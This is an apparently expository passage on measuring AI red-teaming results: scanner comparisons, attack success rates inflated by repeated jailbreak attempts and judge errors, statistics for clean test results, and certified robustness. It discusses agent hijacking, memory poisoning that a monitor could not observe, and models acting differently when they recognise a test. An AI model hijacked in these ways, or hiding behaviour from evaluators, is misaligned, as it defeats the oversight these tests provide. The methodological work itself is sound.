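*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam on 46 scenarios in 10 open-source agent applications. Each tool tried every scenario three times. The researchers checked each application's records for the harm itself, such as an outgoing email that contained customer data, instead of relying on the tools' own verdicts.

PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%). Dreadnode's total score varied more between its three rounds than the average scores varied between tools, so these results are weak evidence for preferring one tool to another.

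The tools mostly found the same weaknesses. Together they succeeded in 18 scenarios, and all four succeeded in 12 of these. PyRIT and Dreadnode each succeeded in 15, Promptfoo in 14 and DeepTeam in 12. In four scenarios only one tool succeeded, and only once in three attempts, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. A team might gain about as much from repeating a test as from adding a second tool.

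None of the four tools succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving a banking assistant, a smart home and a program for managing servers. All four used GPT models to write their attacks and were limited to ten turns in a conversation or a single planted text, so they could easily have missed the same weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that the tools did not demonstrate an attack under these conditions.

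Tools can also score replies incorrectly. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) notes that garak scores replies mainly by matching text, while PyRIT uses a language model as the judge. Two tools could therefore report different success rates for identical replies.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in garak. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and assessed them with both garak's own judges and a language model. The two assessments differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

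The researchers then used a second language model as a reference. Across the 22 categories, garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time, while the first language model agreed with it 89% of the time. Garak's accuracy ranged from 100% in one category to 21% for requests to write malware and 2% for misleading claims. Its simple rules did better than the first language model in four categories, so combining the two would work best.

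These accuracy figures depend on the reference model, which might make some of the same mistakes as the first model. Its judgments matched a person's on 93% of 200 replies, but that person was one of the study's authors. The study also used garak 0.13.2, and NVIDIA has since released newer versions. Even so, an error rate near 28% could hide a modest difference between two models. A garak user should read a sample of replies in each category before acting on the score.

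Other comparisons rely on the reviewers' opinions of each tool. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, adapt a table from an earlier review. The table lists these weaknesses: garak relies on fixed attacks, ART requires expert knowledge, and Counterfit's fixed configuration makes it hard to adapt to complex, changing attacks. The criticism of Counterfit matches the evidence on how it works, but the table contains no measured rates, and its compilers are promoting their own framework.

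### What a scan with published attacks is worth

When a published attack fails, this shows only that the system resisted that attack with those settings and that number of queries. Another attack might still succeed, as might the same attack with more queries. A Counterfit report in which all 13 attacks on a fraud filter failed should therefore list the attacks, their settings and the number of queries each one used, and state whether anybody tried to design an attack around the filter's particular defences.

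Defenders of routine scans can reply that many attackers use cheap attacks that are already public. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios, and a company would want to know that before a customer found out. A full garak scan also cost only about $15 in model fees in the study by Erez and colleagues, and runs in the comparison of four tools averaged between one and just over two minutes, depending on the tool.

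Published attacks are especially useful for detecting regressions, which are old faults that return after an update. If an attack worked before a repair and fails afterwards, the tester knows that the attack can work. If it later succeeds again, that is a clear warning that something has changed. The failure of an attack that has never worked on any version is much weaker evidence, because the attack software may be faulty.

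A library of attacks becomes less useful as developers train their models to resist the attacks in it. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but a search could hijack the model in 75% of scenarios, so a company that ran only the fixed attack would have been falsely reassured. Counterfit's collection has not changed since 2023. It can still reveal an old weakness, but a clean result is little evidence that a model resists newer methods.

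### What the laboratory leaves out

Some laboratory conditions favour the attacker. In the re-test of 12 defences, the search had access to a filter's confidence that an input was malicious, which a company would normally hide. Competitors watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, whereas an outsider who sends an email with hidden instructions may see nothing. Attackers could also send hundreds of suspicious queries without having an account blocked.

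An attacker can avoid some of these obstacles by buying the product and practising on a private copy. Real attackers may also have months to work and can choose their own goals. In an experiment, the researchers set the goal, so they will not find a different route, such as the stolen password that Microsoft's testers assumed in the Azure exercise.

The test environments are also simpler than a real company's. AgentDojo's bank accounts and messages are simulated. Zhou and colleagues used real applications, but replaced the trading service with a simulation and Gmail with an imitation so that they could reset everything after each run. These choices make the comparison fair, but they leave out the fraud teams, spending limits and approval steps that might stop an attack. They also leave out the forgotten permissions and old software that might help an attack succeed.

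## What an attack success rate measures

Most of the scans and experiments described so far produce an attack success rate, which people use to rank models, defences and attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these rankings do not follow from the rates. All six researchers work at Microsoft, whose own red teaming service reports such rates.

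An attack success rate is an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat each figure as an estimate of a probability in a wider population. Similarly, a tester tries a few hundred attacks to estimate how likely attacks of that kind are to succeed.

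### The probability behind the rate

Four choices determine which probability a test estimates. The threat model sets what the attacker knows and can do. The goals in the test are a sample of those a real attacker might have. The judge applies a definition of success to each attempt, and may apply it badly. A rule combines several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Changing any of these can change the rate, even if the model under test stays the same.

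Differences in how attempts are combined cause a lot of confusion about attack success rates. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines the rate as the number of jailbroken responses divided by the number of inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually give the share of goals met. If a tester tries each of ten goals ten times and achieves each one once, the first definition gives 10% and the second gives 100%.

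Testers can also combine the results from different wordings of a request in several ways. Suppose they try five wordings on ten harmful requests. The first wording works on four requests, the second on two others, the third on two more, and the last two never work.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all 50 attempts that succeed | 16% |
| Share of requests on which the best single wording succeeds | 40% |
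| Share of requests on which at least one wording succeeds | 80% |

Researchers have published both the second and the third kind of figure under the name "Top-1". The second kind can also overstate the attack's success if testers pick the best wording and measure it on the same ten requests, because that wording may have scored highest partly by luck. CAISI avoided this in its agent-hijacking tests by trying its new attacks on tasks it had held back.

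A success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Dividing successes by attempts gives the chance that a typical attempt works. That chance falls if beginners make many weak attempts, so a company worried about one skilled attacker needs a different figure.

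### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. For example, if one treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, that doesn't show the first treatment is better. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure the probability it is supposed to estimate. A larger sample reduces random error but cannot fix a comparison that fails either condition.

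Even with the same test, testers can't fairly compare two versions of a model if developers trained the newer one on the test's questions. Fair comparisons can also use different tests. To compare toxic speech in English and French, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different test material for each language.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

The paper's main example of a mismatch is a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. Yangsibo Huang's group reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG, an open-box method that searches for text to add to a request. Huang's method collected 392 replies to each request by varying how the model chose its words, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. GCG searched for 500 steps but got only one reply per request.

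If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so an attack would almost always succeed on a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100. Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking one reply with a scoring model gives a modestly lower figure than judging all 392.

The figures 0.89 and 0.31 therefore do not show whether Huang's method is better or worse than GCG. A fairer test would give GCG 392 tries too, using the candidates it produces during its search. The 0.89 is still useful to a defender whose attackers can easily ask hundreds of times, because it describes the risk from that many attempts, though Huang's method itself may contribute little to the result.

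A second experiment tested how much repeating a request raises the success rate by itself. Junjie Chu's group had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, trying each method about 50 times per request but the plain, unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and her co-authors sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually varied replies, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

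The best jailbreak in Chu's study reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should at least beat plain repetition with 50 tries.

### Why rates grow at different speeds

The formula applies to one goal at a time. Using it with an average success rate can give a badly wrong answer, because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose attacks on a model have an average single-try success rate of 20%. If two goals in ten are reached on every try and the other eight never are, the rate is still 20% after 49 tries. If each goal is reached on a fifth of tries, the rate after 49 tries is almost 100%.

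Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated Huang's experiment on Llama 2 13B. The single-try success rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings. But as the replies became more varied, many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, and the success rate for 49 tries rose. Huang's group had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable, but for a single try this was mostly untrue of Llama 2 13B.

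The same reasoning applies to CAISI's result for hijacked agents, where 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each independent attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than the average suggested, and an agent's owner would want to know which ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve. They model the success probabilities of different requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, when the number of tries N is large, the share of requests that have failed every time shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N^c, where c depends on how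 many requests are very unlikely to succeed on any one try. Suppose 60% of requests have failed every time after 100 tries. After 1,000 tries, that share would be about 30% if c were 0.3, or about 48% if c were 0.1.

The ranking of two attacks can therefore change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the request did worse than another attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on one try would mislead anyone facing an attacker who can try fifteen times.

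With 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate for 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. This could save a red team a lot of testing. The prediction applies only to the same attack, model, judge and kind of request, and it assumes that tries are independent. A prediction for 1,000 tries would overstate the danger from an attacker whose account the company blocks after 20 suspicious messages.

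### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss real successes and can count failures as successes. Let a be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts. For single attempts, the rate a tester should expect to see is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, with a = 0.5. On the first system's replies, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On the second system's replies, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the expected rate is 0.60, which makes the second system look clearly less safe. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, so reporting only its overall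 accuracy would hide the difference in its errors.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the first system's true rate were 2%, the same judge would report about 17%, and nearly all the apparent successes would be false positives.

A judge's false positives inflate the success rate more when an attack is tried repeatedly. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the judge's mistakes are independent and one flagged reply counts as a success, the reported rate after 392 tries would be 98%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents this kind of inflation. In one comparison, an attack that generates many replies and keeps the most harmful-looking one had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

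The study used 6,642 replies that people had labelled. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automated safety judges did little better than guessing. This result may not hold for all replies, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The labelled set therefore left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and all the successes that that judge had missed. The study recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

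Judges can also undercount harmful replies. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 replies from one model to eight language models acting as judges, with the same instructions. The share of replies they classed as complying with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models gave the lowest figures, and they often classed a harmful answer as evasive if it was written as a story or a historical account. Human annotators who labelled a sample of the replies put the share at about 27%, which suggests that the low figures were wrong.

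One of the small judges labelled none of a second model's replies as compliant, yet it agreed with a stronger judge on 78% of them because most were refusals, which both judges recognised. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of replies in each category. A reader who sees 180 evasive replies and no compliant ones has good reason to check some by hand.

### Correcting for the judge

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate:

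a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of the replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from that sample in the final result. In one of its examples, the judge's measured rate is 30%, but its false positive rate is also 30%, so the best estimate of the true rate is zero. Narrowing the uncertainty to less than ten percentage points would take about 200 labelled replies, even with an unlimited number of unlabelled ones.

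Measuring the judge's errors once and using them for every model can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the rates uncorrected. In the example above, applying the first system's error rates to the second would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 ≈ 0.73, widening the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Two models answered biology questions, and a judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Applying the same correction to both models then gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. The same arithmetic applies when a judge marks attacks. The danger is greatest when TPR and FPR are close, because the correction divides by the difference between them, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. Testers should therefore check the judge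 separately on each model they compare.

Judges do appear to treat models differently in jailbreak tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for a Claude Haiku model and 40% for a Claude Sonnet model. When ChatGPT judged the attack, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The two judges disagreed about which model was safer, so at least one of them must have been misleading.

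### What counts as a success

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate depends on how a harmful reply is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) also requires the instructions to be correct, which rules out many apparent jailbreaks. The first definition suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training withstood the attack, while the second is closer to the harm an attacker could do with the answer. Rates measured under the two definitions cannot be compared.

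Smaller decisions about how to classify replies also affect the attack success rate. Some models respond to a question about stealing card data by explaining how to protect it. When Bin Safi classed such replies as evasive instead of as refusals, the share of replies that were not refusals rose by 8.9 percentage points for one judge, although the replies were the same. The share classed as compliant barely changed. A report that defines success as "the model did not refuse" is therefore much more sensitive to this decision than one that counts only harmful answers.

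### Test requests that break no policy

A test can also fail because its supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chu's group wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of content that AI companies' policies restrict. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that harmless requests were a simpler explanation for these rates than very unsafe models. The adult-content category, for example, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

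They then checked all ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, without enough detail for it to do so. The researchers also examined Llama 3's replies and found that it refused the one clear violation. Chu's group had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as failures to enforce an explicit ban.

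The count of one, two and seven is a judgment, and other readers might classify some borderline cases differently. But all ten would be violations only under a very strict reading.

The choice of requests also limits comparisons between kinds of harm. If a model fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the requests about adult content may have been easier to satisfy. The comparison makes sense if both sets are samples of what real users ask, because the rates then indicate how often each problem occurs in use. Srivastava and colleagues similarly want a bank's chatbot to be tested with inputs about banking and finance, and they warn against comparing different applications on the rate alone.

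### The same problem with classifiers

Chouldechova and colleagues analyze only prompt-based attacks, but the two conditions apply equally to the evasion attacks that Counterfit runs. Success is usually easier to judge with evasion attacks, but the rate still depends on how much the attacker may change the input and how many queries they may send.

Suppose a fraud filter catches five fraudulent transactions, and the smallest changes that would get them through have sizes 0.3, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 4. An ideal attack limited to changes of 0.5 succeeds on one of the five, or 20%. With a limit of 1.2 it succeeds on 60%, and with a limit of 2 on 80%. With no limit, a rate of 100% would give no information about the filter. A curve of success rates at different limits is more informative than any single rate.

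The success rate also depends on the query limit. If the tester stops HopSkipJump before it has shrunk its change below the size limit, the attack counts as a failure, so two scans of the same filter with different query limits can give different rates.

The choice of records affects the success rate just as the choice of requests does in a jailbreak test. Suppose a bank tests its filter on 100 known frauds, and the filter misses 20 of them without any attack. An attack then gets 40 of the other 80 through. The attack succeeded on 50% of the frauds that the filter would have caught, but 60% of all the frauds got past. Both figures are correct, but if either one is called "the success rate" without explanation, readers may wrongly compare it with a rate calculated the other way.

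### When a rate is unnecessary

Red teamers often look for examples of failure, including kinds nobody had thought of, rather than trying to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and their argument does not apply to such work. Microsoft's testers, for example, did not need a success rate to show that an outdated video program exposed a server.

A collection of examples is a poor basis for a score because testers who look for new failures follow promising leads and drop the rest. The share of their attempts that succeed therefore reflects how they searched. A team that wants both examples and a rate should plan a separate set of tests for the rate.

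### What a report must state

Readers usually cannot fix an unclear rate afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues often found definitions ambiguous and the calculation missing from the published code, and they had to run new experiments because existing records lacked the necessary detail. Counterfit's default log, which keeps only the number of queries, would cause the same trouble. For two scans to be comparable, each report needs to give:

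- the exact version of the target, its settings, and any filters or other controls around it;
- what the attacker could see and do, and whether the testers developed the attack on this target or on another model;
- where the goals or records came from, how the testers chose them, and which policy or rule a success would break;
- the attacks and the version of the software that ran them, including whether anyone adapted them to the target's defences;
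- the limits on tries, queries and changes to the input, and whether testing stopped at the first success;
- the rule for combining attempts, with the number of successes and attempts for each goal;
- the definition of success, the judge's version and full instructions, and the number of results in each category;
- the judge's error rates on each target, based on a sample that people have checked, and how often it contradicts itself when it judges the same reply again.

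Inconsistent verdicts from a judge matter most in small tests. When Bin Safi ran one judge three times on the same 900 replies, its verdicts disagreed on about 12% of them, but the overall compliance rate moved by only 0.4 percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out. With only 20 replies, a few changed verdicts could decide which of two models looks safer.

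## What a test that finds nothing can prove

Suppose a team sends a chatbot the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection, and the chatbot refuses them all. This is a null result, meaning that no attack succeeded. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher because 520 attempts can easily miss a rare failure.

### The rule of three

If each attempt independently has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance that n attempts cause none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 clean attempts, the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one failure in 174. If the chatbot receives 100,000 such requests a month, the result is compatible with up to about 570 failures a month.

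The 95% confidence in this limit means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find nothing. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what else the team knows about the model.

Doctors use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similar questions apply to a red team's report, because a judge that misses harmful replies can make an unsafe model look safe. The rule's result, 3/n, is also an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' use of 3/n can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it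 is.

A single failure increases the number of trials needed to meet a standard. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers control software trained by trial and error, gives the number needed to show with 90% confidence that a system fails at most 5% of the time. It takes 45 trials if none fail and 77 if one does. Testers should choose the number of trials in advance. If they run 45 trials and add 32 more only after seeing exactly one failure, a system that fails 5% of the time has about a 14.5% chance of passing, instead of 10%.

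### How often an unsafe system passes

If a system fails once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 520 attempts has about a 59% chance (0.999^520) of finding no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many trials it takes to make such false passes rare.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials find nothing | Trials needed to keep false passes below 5% |
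|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur reviewed eight public test collections. Seven are large enough to test for a failure rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 items, is too small to test for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur concludes that these collections can support useful claims about common harms, but that claims about rare, catastrophic harms need other evidence.

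That conclusion depends partly on how many trials a tester can run. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Automated tools may make more attempts practical, but writing 100,000 unrelated requests is much harder than sending them. A more sensitive judge, which counts borderline replies as well as full failures, can reduce the number of trials needed because those events are more common, but the result then describes the broader category.

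Comparing two models takes more trials than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. A small test that finds no significant difference between two versions is therefore weak evidence that an update did no harm.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

To weigh a clean result, a tester needs to know how likely it would be from an unsafe system and how likely from an acceptable one. Let q1 be the chance that one trial elicits a failure from the unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it elicits one from the acceptable system. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

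[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n.

To update the odds that a system is unsafe, the tester multiplies them by the probability that an unsafe system would pass every trial, divided by the probability that a safe one would. Suppose the tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1%, which the company considers unsafe, or 0.05%, which it would accept. After 520 trials with no failures, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be about 0.07 and the probability would fall to 7%.

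The ratio depends on which system the model is compared with. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time, compared with a system that never fails, the ratio is 0.999^520, or 0.59, the same as its chance of a false pass. Kaur usually compares a model with a system that fails half as often, which is more demanding because the two are harder to tell apart.

A test that breaks both systems equally often has a ratio of exactly 1, so finding nothing gives no reason to prefer either explanation. This could happen if the test's supposedly harmful requests break no policy, or if the judge counts harmless replies as failures. It also happens when an attack works on neither system, as with AgentDojo's fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini.

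Kaur illustrates the point with invented rates. If a test breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean results divide those odds by only about 7.6. Both tests have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so that rate alone does not show how much a clean result lowers the odds.

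A test that finds no failures can even shift the odds between two possible failure rates more than a test that finds one. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 trials with no failures favour the lower rate by a factor of almost 14, while a single failure in 520 trials favours it by a factor of about 7. The single failure still favours the lower rate because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. This comparison is about how often a model fails, not whether it can fail at all.

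### Checking that the test can find a weakness

To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, which is a system they know to be vulnerable. For a fraud filter, this could be an earlier version with a weakness that the bank has since repaired. Testers run the whole test on the control and count how often they find the weakness. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report the result.

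A small control leaves q1, the chance that the test finds the weakness when it is present, uncertain. If the test finds the weakness in nine of ten tries, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% lower limit is about 61%. If q0, the chance of a false alarm, is 10%, one clean result would divide the odds that the weakness is present by nine using the estimate, but only by about 2.3 using the lower limit.

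Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Testers who know only an upper limit for q0 can use that limit in the formula. This is the cautious choice because it makes the clean result look weaker.

Researchers have used positive controls to expose many poor tests of image classifiers. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) examined the evidence for 13 published defences. They replaced the final stage of each defended classifier with one trained to make a known mistake. For each image they used, at least one small change within the limit set by the defence's developers was certain to alter the answer. They then ran the developers' own attack on this weakened copy.

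In 11 of the 13 cases, the attack did not reliably find the planted weakness. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. The control also included random guessing, to check that the planted weakness was not too easy to find. Passing the control is only a minimum requirement, since an attack that finds a planted weakness may still miss a natural one.

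### What counts as one trial

All these calculations assume independent trials, but test collections often contain many versions of one request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the results in a group are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. For groups of m requests, a common approximation is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 requests count as about 274 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

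The correction can be much larger. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) covers 141 successful attacks that planted text in an agent's memory. A monitor could not observe the agent reading that text in any of them. An early draft treated the 141 cases as independent and put the upper limit on the rate of observable reads at 2.65%. But the cases came from only nine test configurations, each of which fixed the outcome of its own trials. Allowing for this raised the limit to between 8.8% and 41.7%, depending on the assumed correlation, and the researchers withdrew their claim to greater precision.

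Testers also have to choose whether to count prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful reply. Anthropic collected five replies to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce harmful replies, but not the chance that a user receives one.

An adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each message on the last reply, counts as one trial even if it contains 100 messages. To get a second trial, the team must start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way to misuse the formula in the tester's favour. The same rule applies to Counterfit, where HopSkipJump may send thousands of queries about one transaction in a single attempt to disguise a fraud.

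A single attack campaign that finds nothing can still be strong evidence that a system is acceptable. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, that is about as much evidence as 4,400 independent prompts with no failures, when each prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure in an unsafe system and a 0.05% chance in an acceptable one.

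### From the test to real use

The upper limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. A fraud filter that stops every kind of fraud from last year may miss a new kind. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found the test requests about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This is expected because most users are not attackers. The test requests may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

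An agent may also get more chances in use than it had in the test. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers prepare the starting point of each step and run the agent there a few times. Suppose the agent fails all ten runs at each of four steps. The researchers calculated that it could make 185 attempts in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. That number assumes every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the number falls to ten.

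Keeping progress matters so much because the agent then does not need four successes in a row. If each step succeeds on 10% of attempts, an agent that keeps its progress finishes within 40 attempts about 58% of the time, compared with less than 0.4% for one that starts again after every failure. Both figures assume that steps are no easier in real use than from the prepared starting points, which the test does not check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which this step-by-step method underestimated how often agents completed whole tasks.

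A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A positive control does not solve this problem, because the vulnerable model may fail the test while the target passes despite having the same weakness. The measured q1 would then be too high for the target. The trials would also not be independent, since all 520 safe replies could result from the model recognising one format.

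Kaur acknowledges that the failure rates in the paper are assumptions, because developers have published few real rates. The conclusions for rates of 1% and 0.01% should hold under any plausible change in these assumptions, but the exact percentages may not. The eight collections also measure different things. One checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

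Kaur leaves open whether adaptive testing could detect rare failures with far fewer trials. A better attack does reduce the number needed. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the new one 81%. To keep the chance of passing an equally vulnerable agent below 5%, a tester would need 26 independent trials with the old attack but only two with the new one.

### Proof instead of trials

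For some models, mathematicians can prove that no small change to a given input will alter the answer, a guarantee called certified robustness. The linear fraud filter described earlier is a simple case. The example transaction lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, so no change with a straight-line length below 1 can get it past the filter. This holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented, and the proof requires no trials.

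Exact proofs are much harder for neural networks because their boundaries are curved. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that, for labelling every pixel in an image, even the leading verification competitions include only small networks with under a million parameters. For larger classifiers, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which replaces the exact proof with one that has a small, known chance of error.

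Smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. An attacker who alters the original slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies that receive each answer cannot change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the majority answer can withstand. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share p of all possible copies receives the winning answer, where p is above one half, the answer cannot change within a distance of

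R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is about 1.28 when p is 90% and 2.33 when p is 99%. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed distance, or certified radius, is 0.64 when p is 90% and 1.16 when p is 99%. The proof doesn't depend on the model's design, so it works with closed-box access.

Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the software classifies a sample and calculates a lower limit for p. If all n copies in the sample receive the same answer, the limit is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. The rule of three comes from the same formula, with a differently classified copy counted as a failure. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and set α at 0.1%, which supports a radius of at most about 3.8σ, reached when every copy agrees. With 1,000 copies the maximum is about 2.5σ, so using a hundred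 times as many copies extends the maximum radius by about half.

In this case the software draws the noise itself, so the samples are independent and come from the right distribution, two assumptions that cause red teams trouble. When too few of the noisy copies get the same label, the smoothed classifier abstains, and an attacker can sometimes cause this on purpose.

### How far certificates reach

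On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 is small, allowing an attacker to change one colour value in a pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 on a scale of 255.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. The classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 identified 67% of unaltered images, while the one that did best at a radius of 3 identified 44%. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reduced this tradeoff by choosing the noise level separately for each image. They report a 17% gain on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

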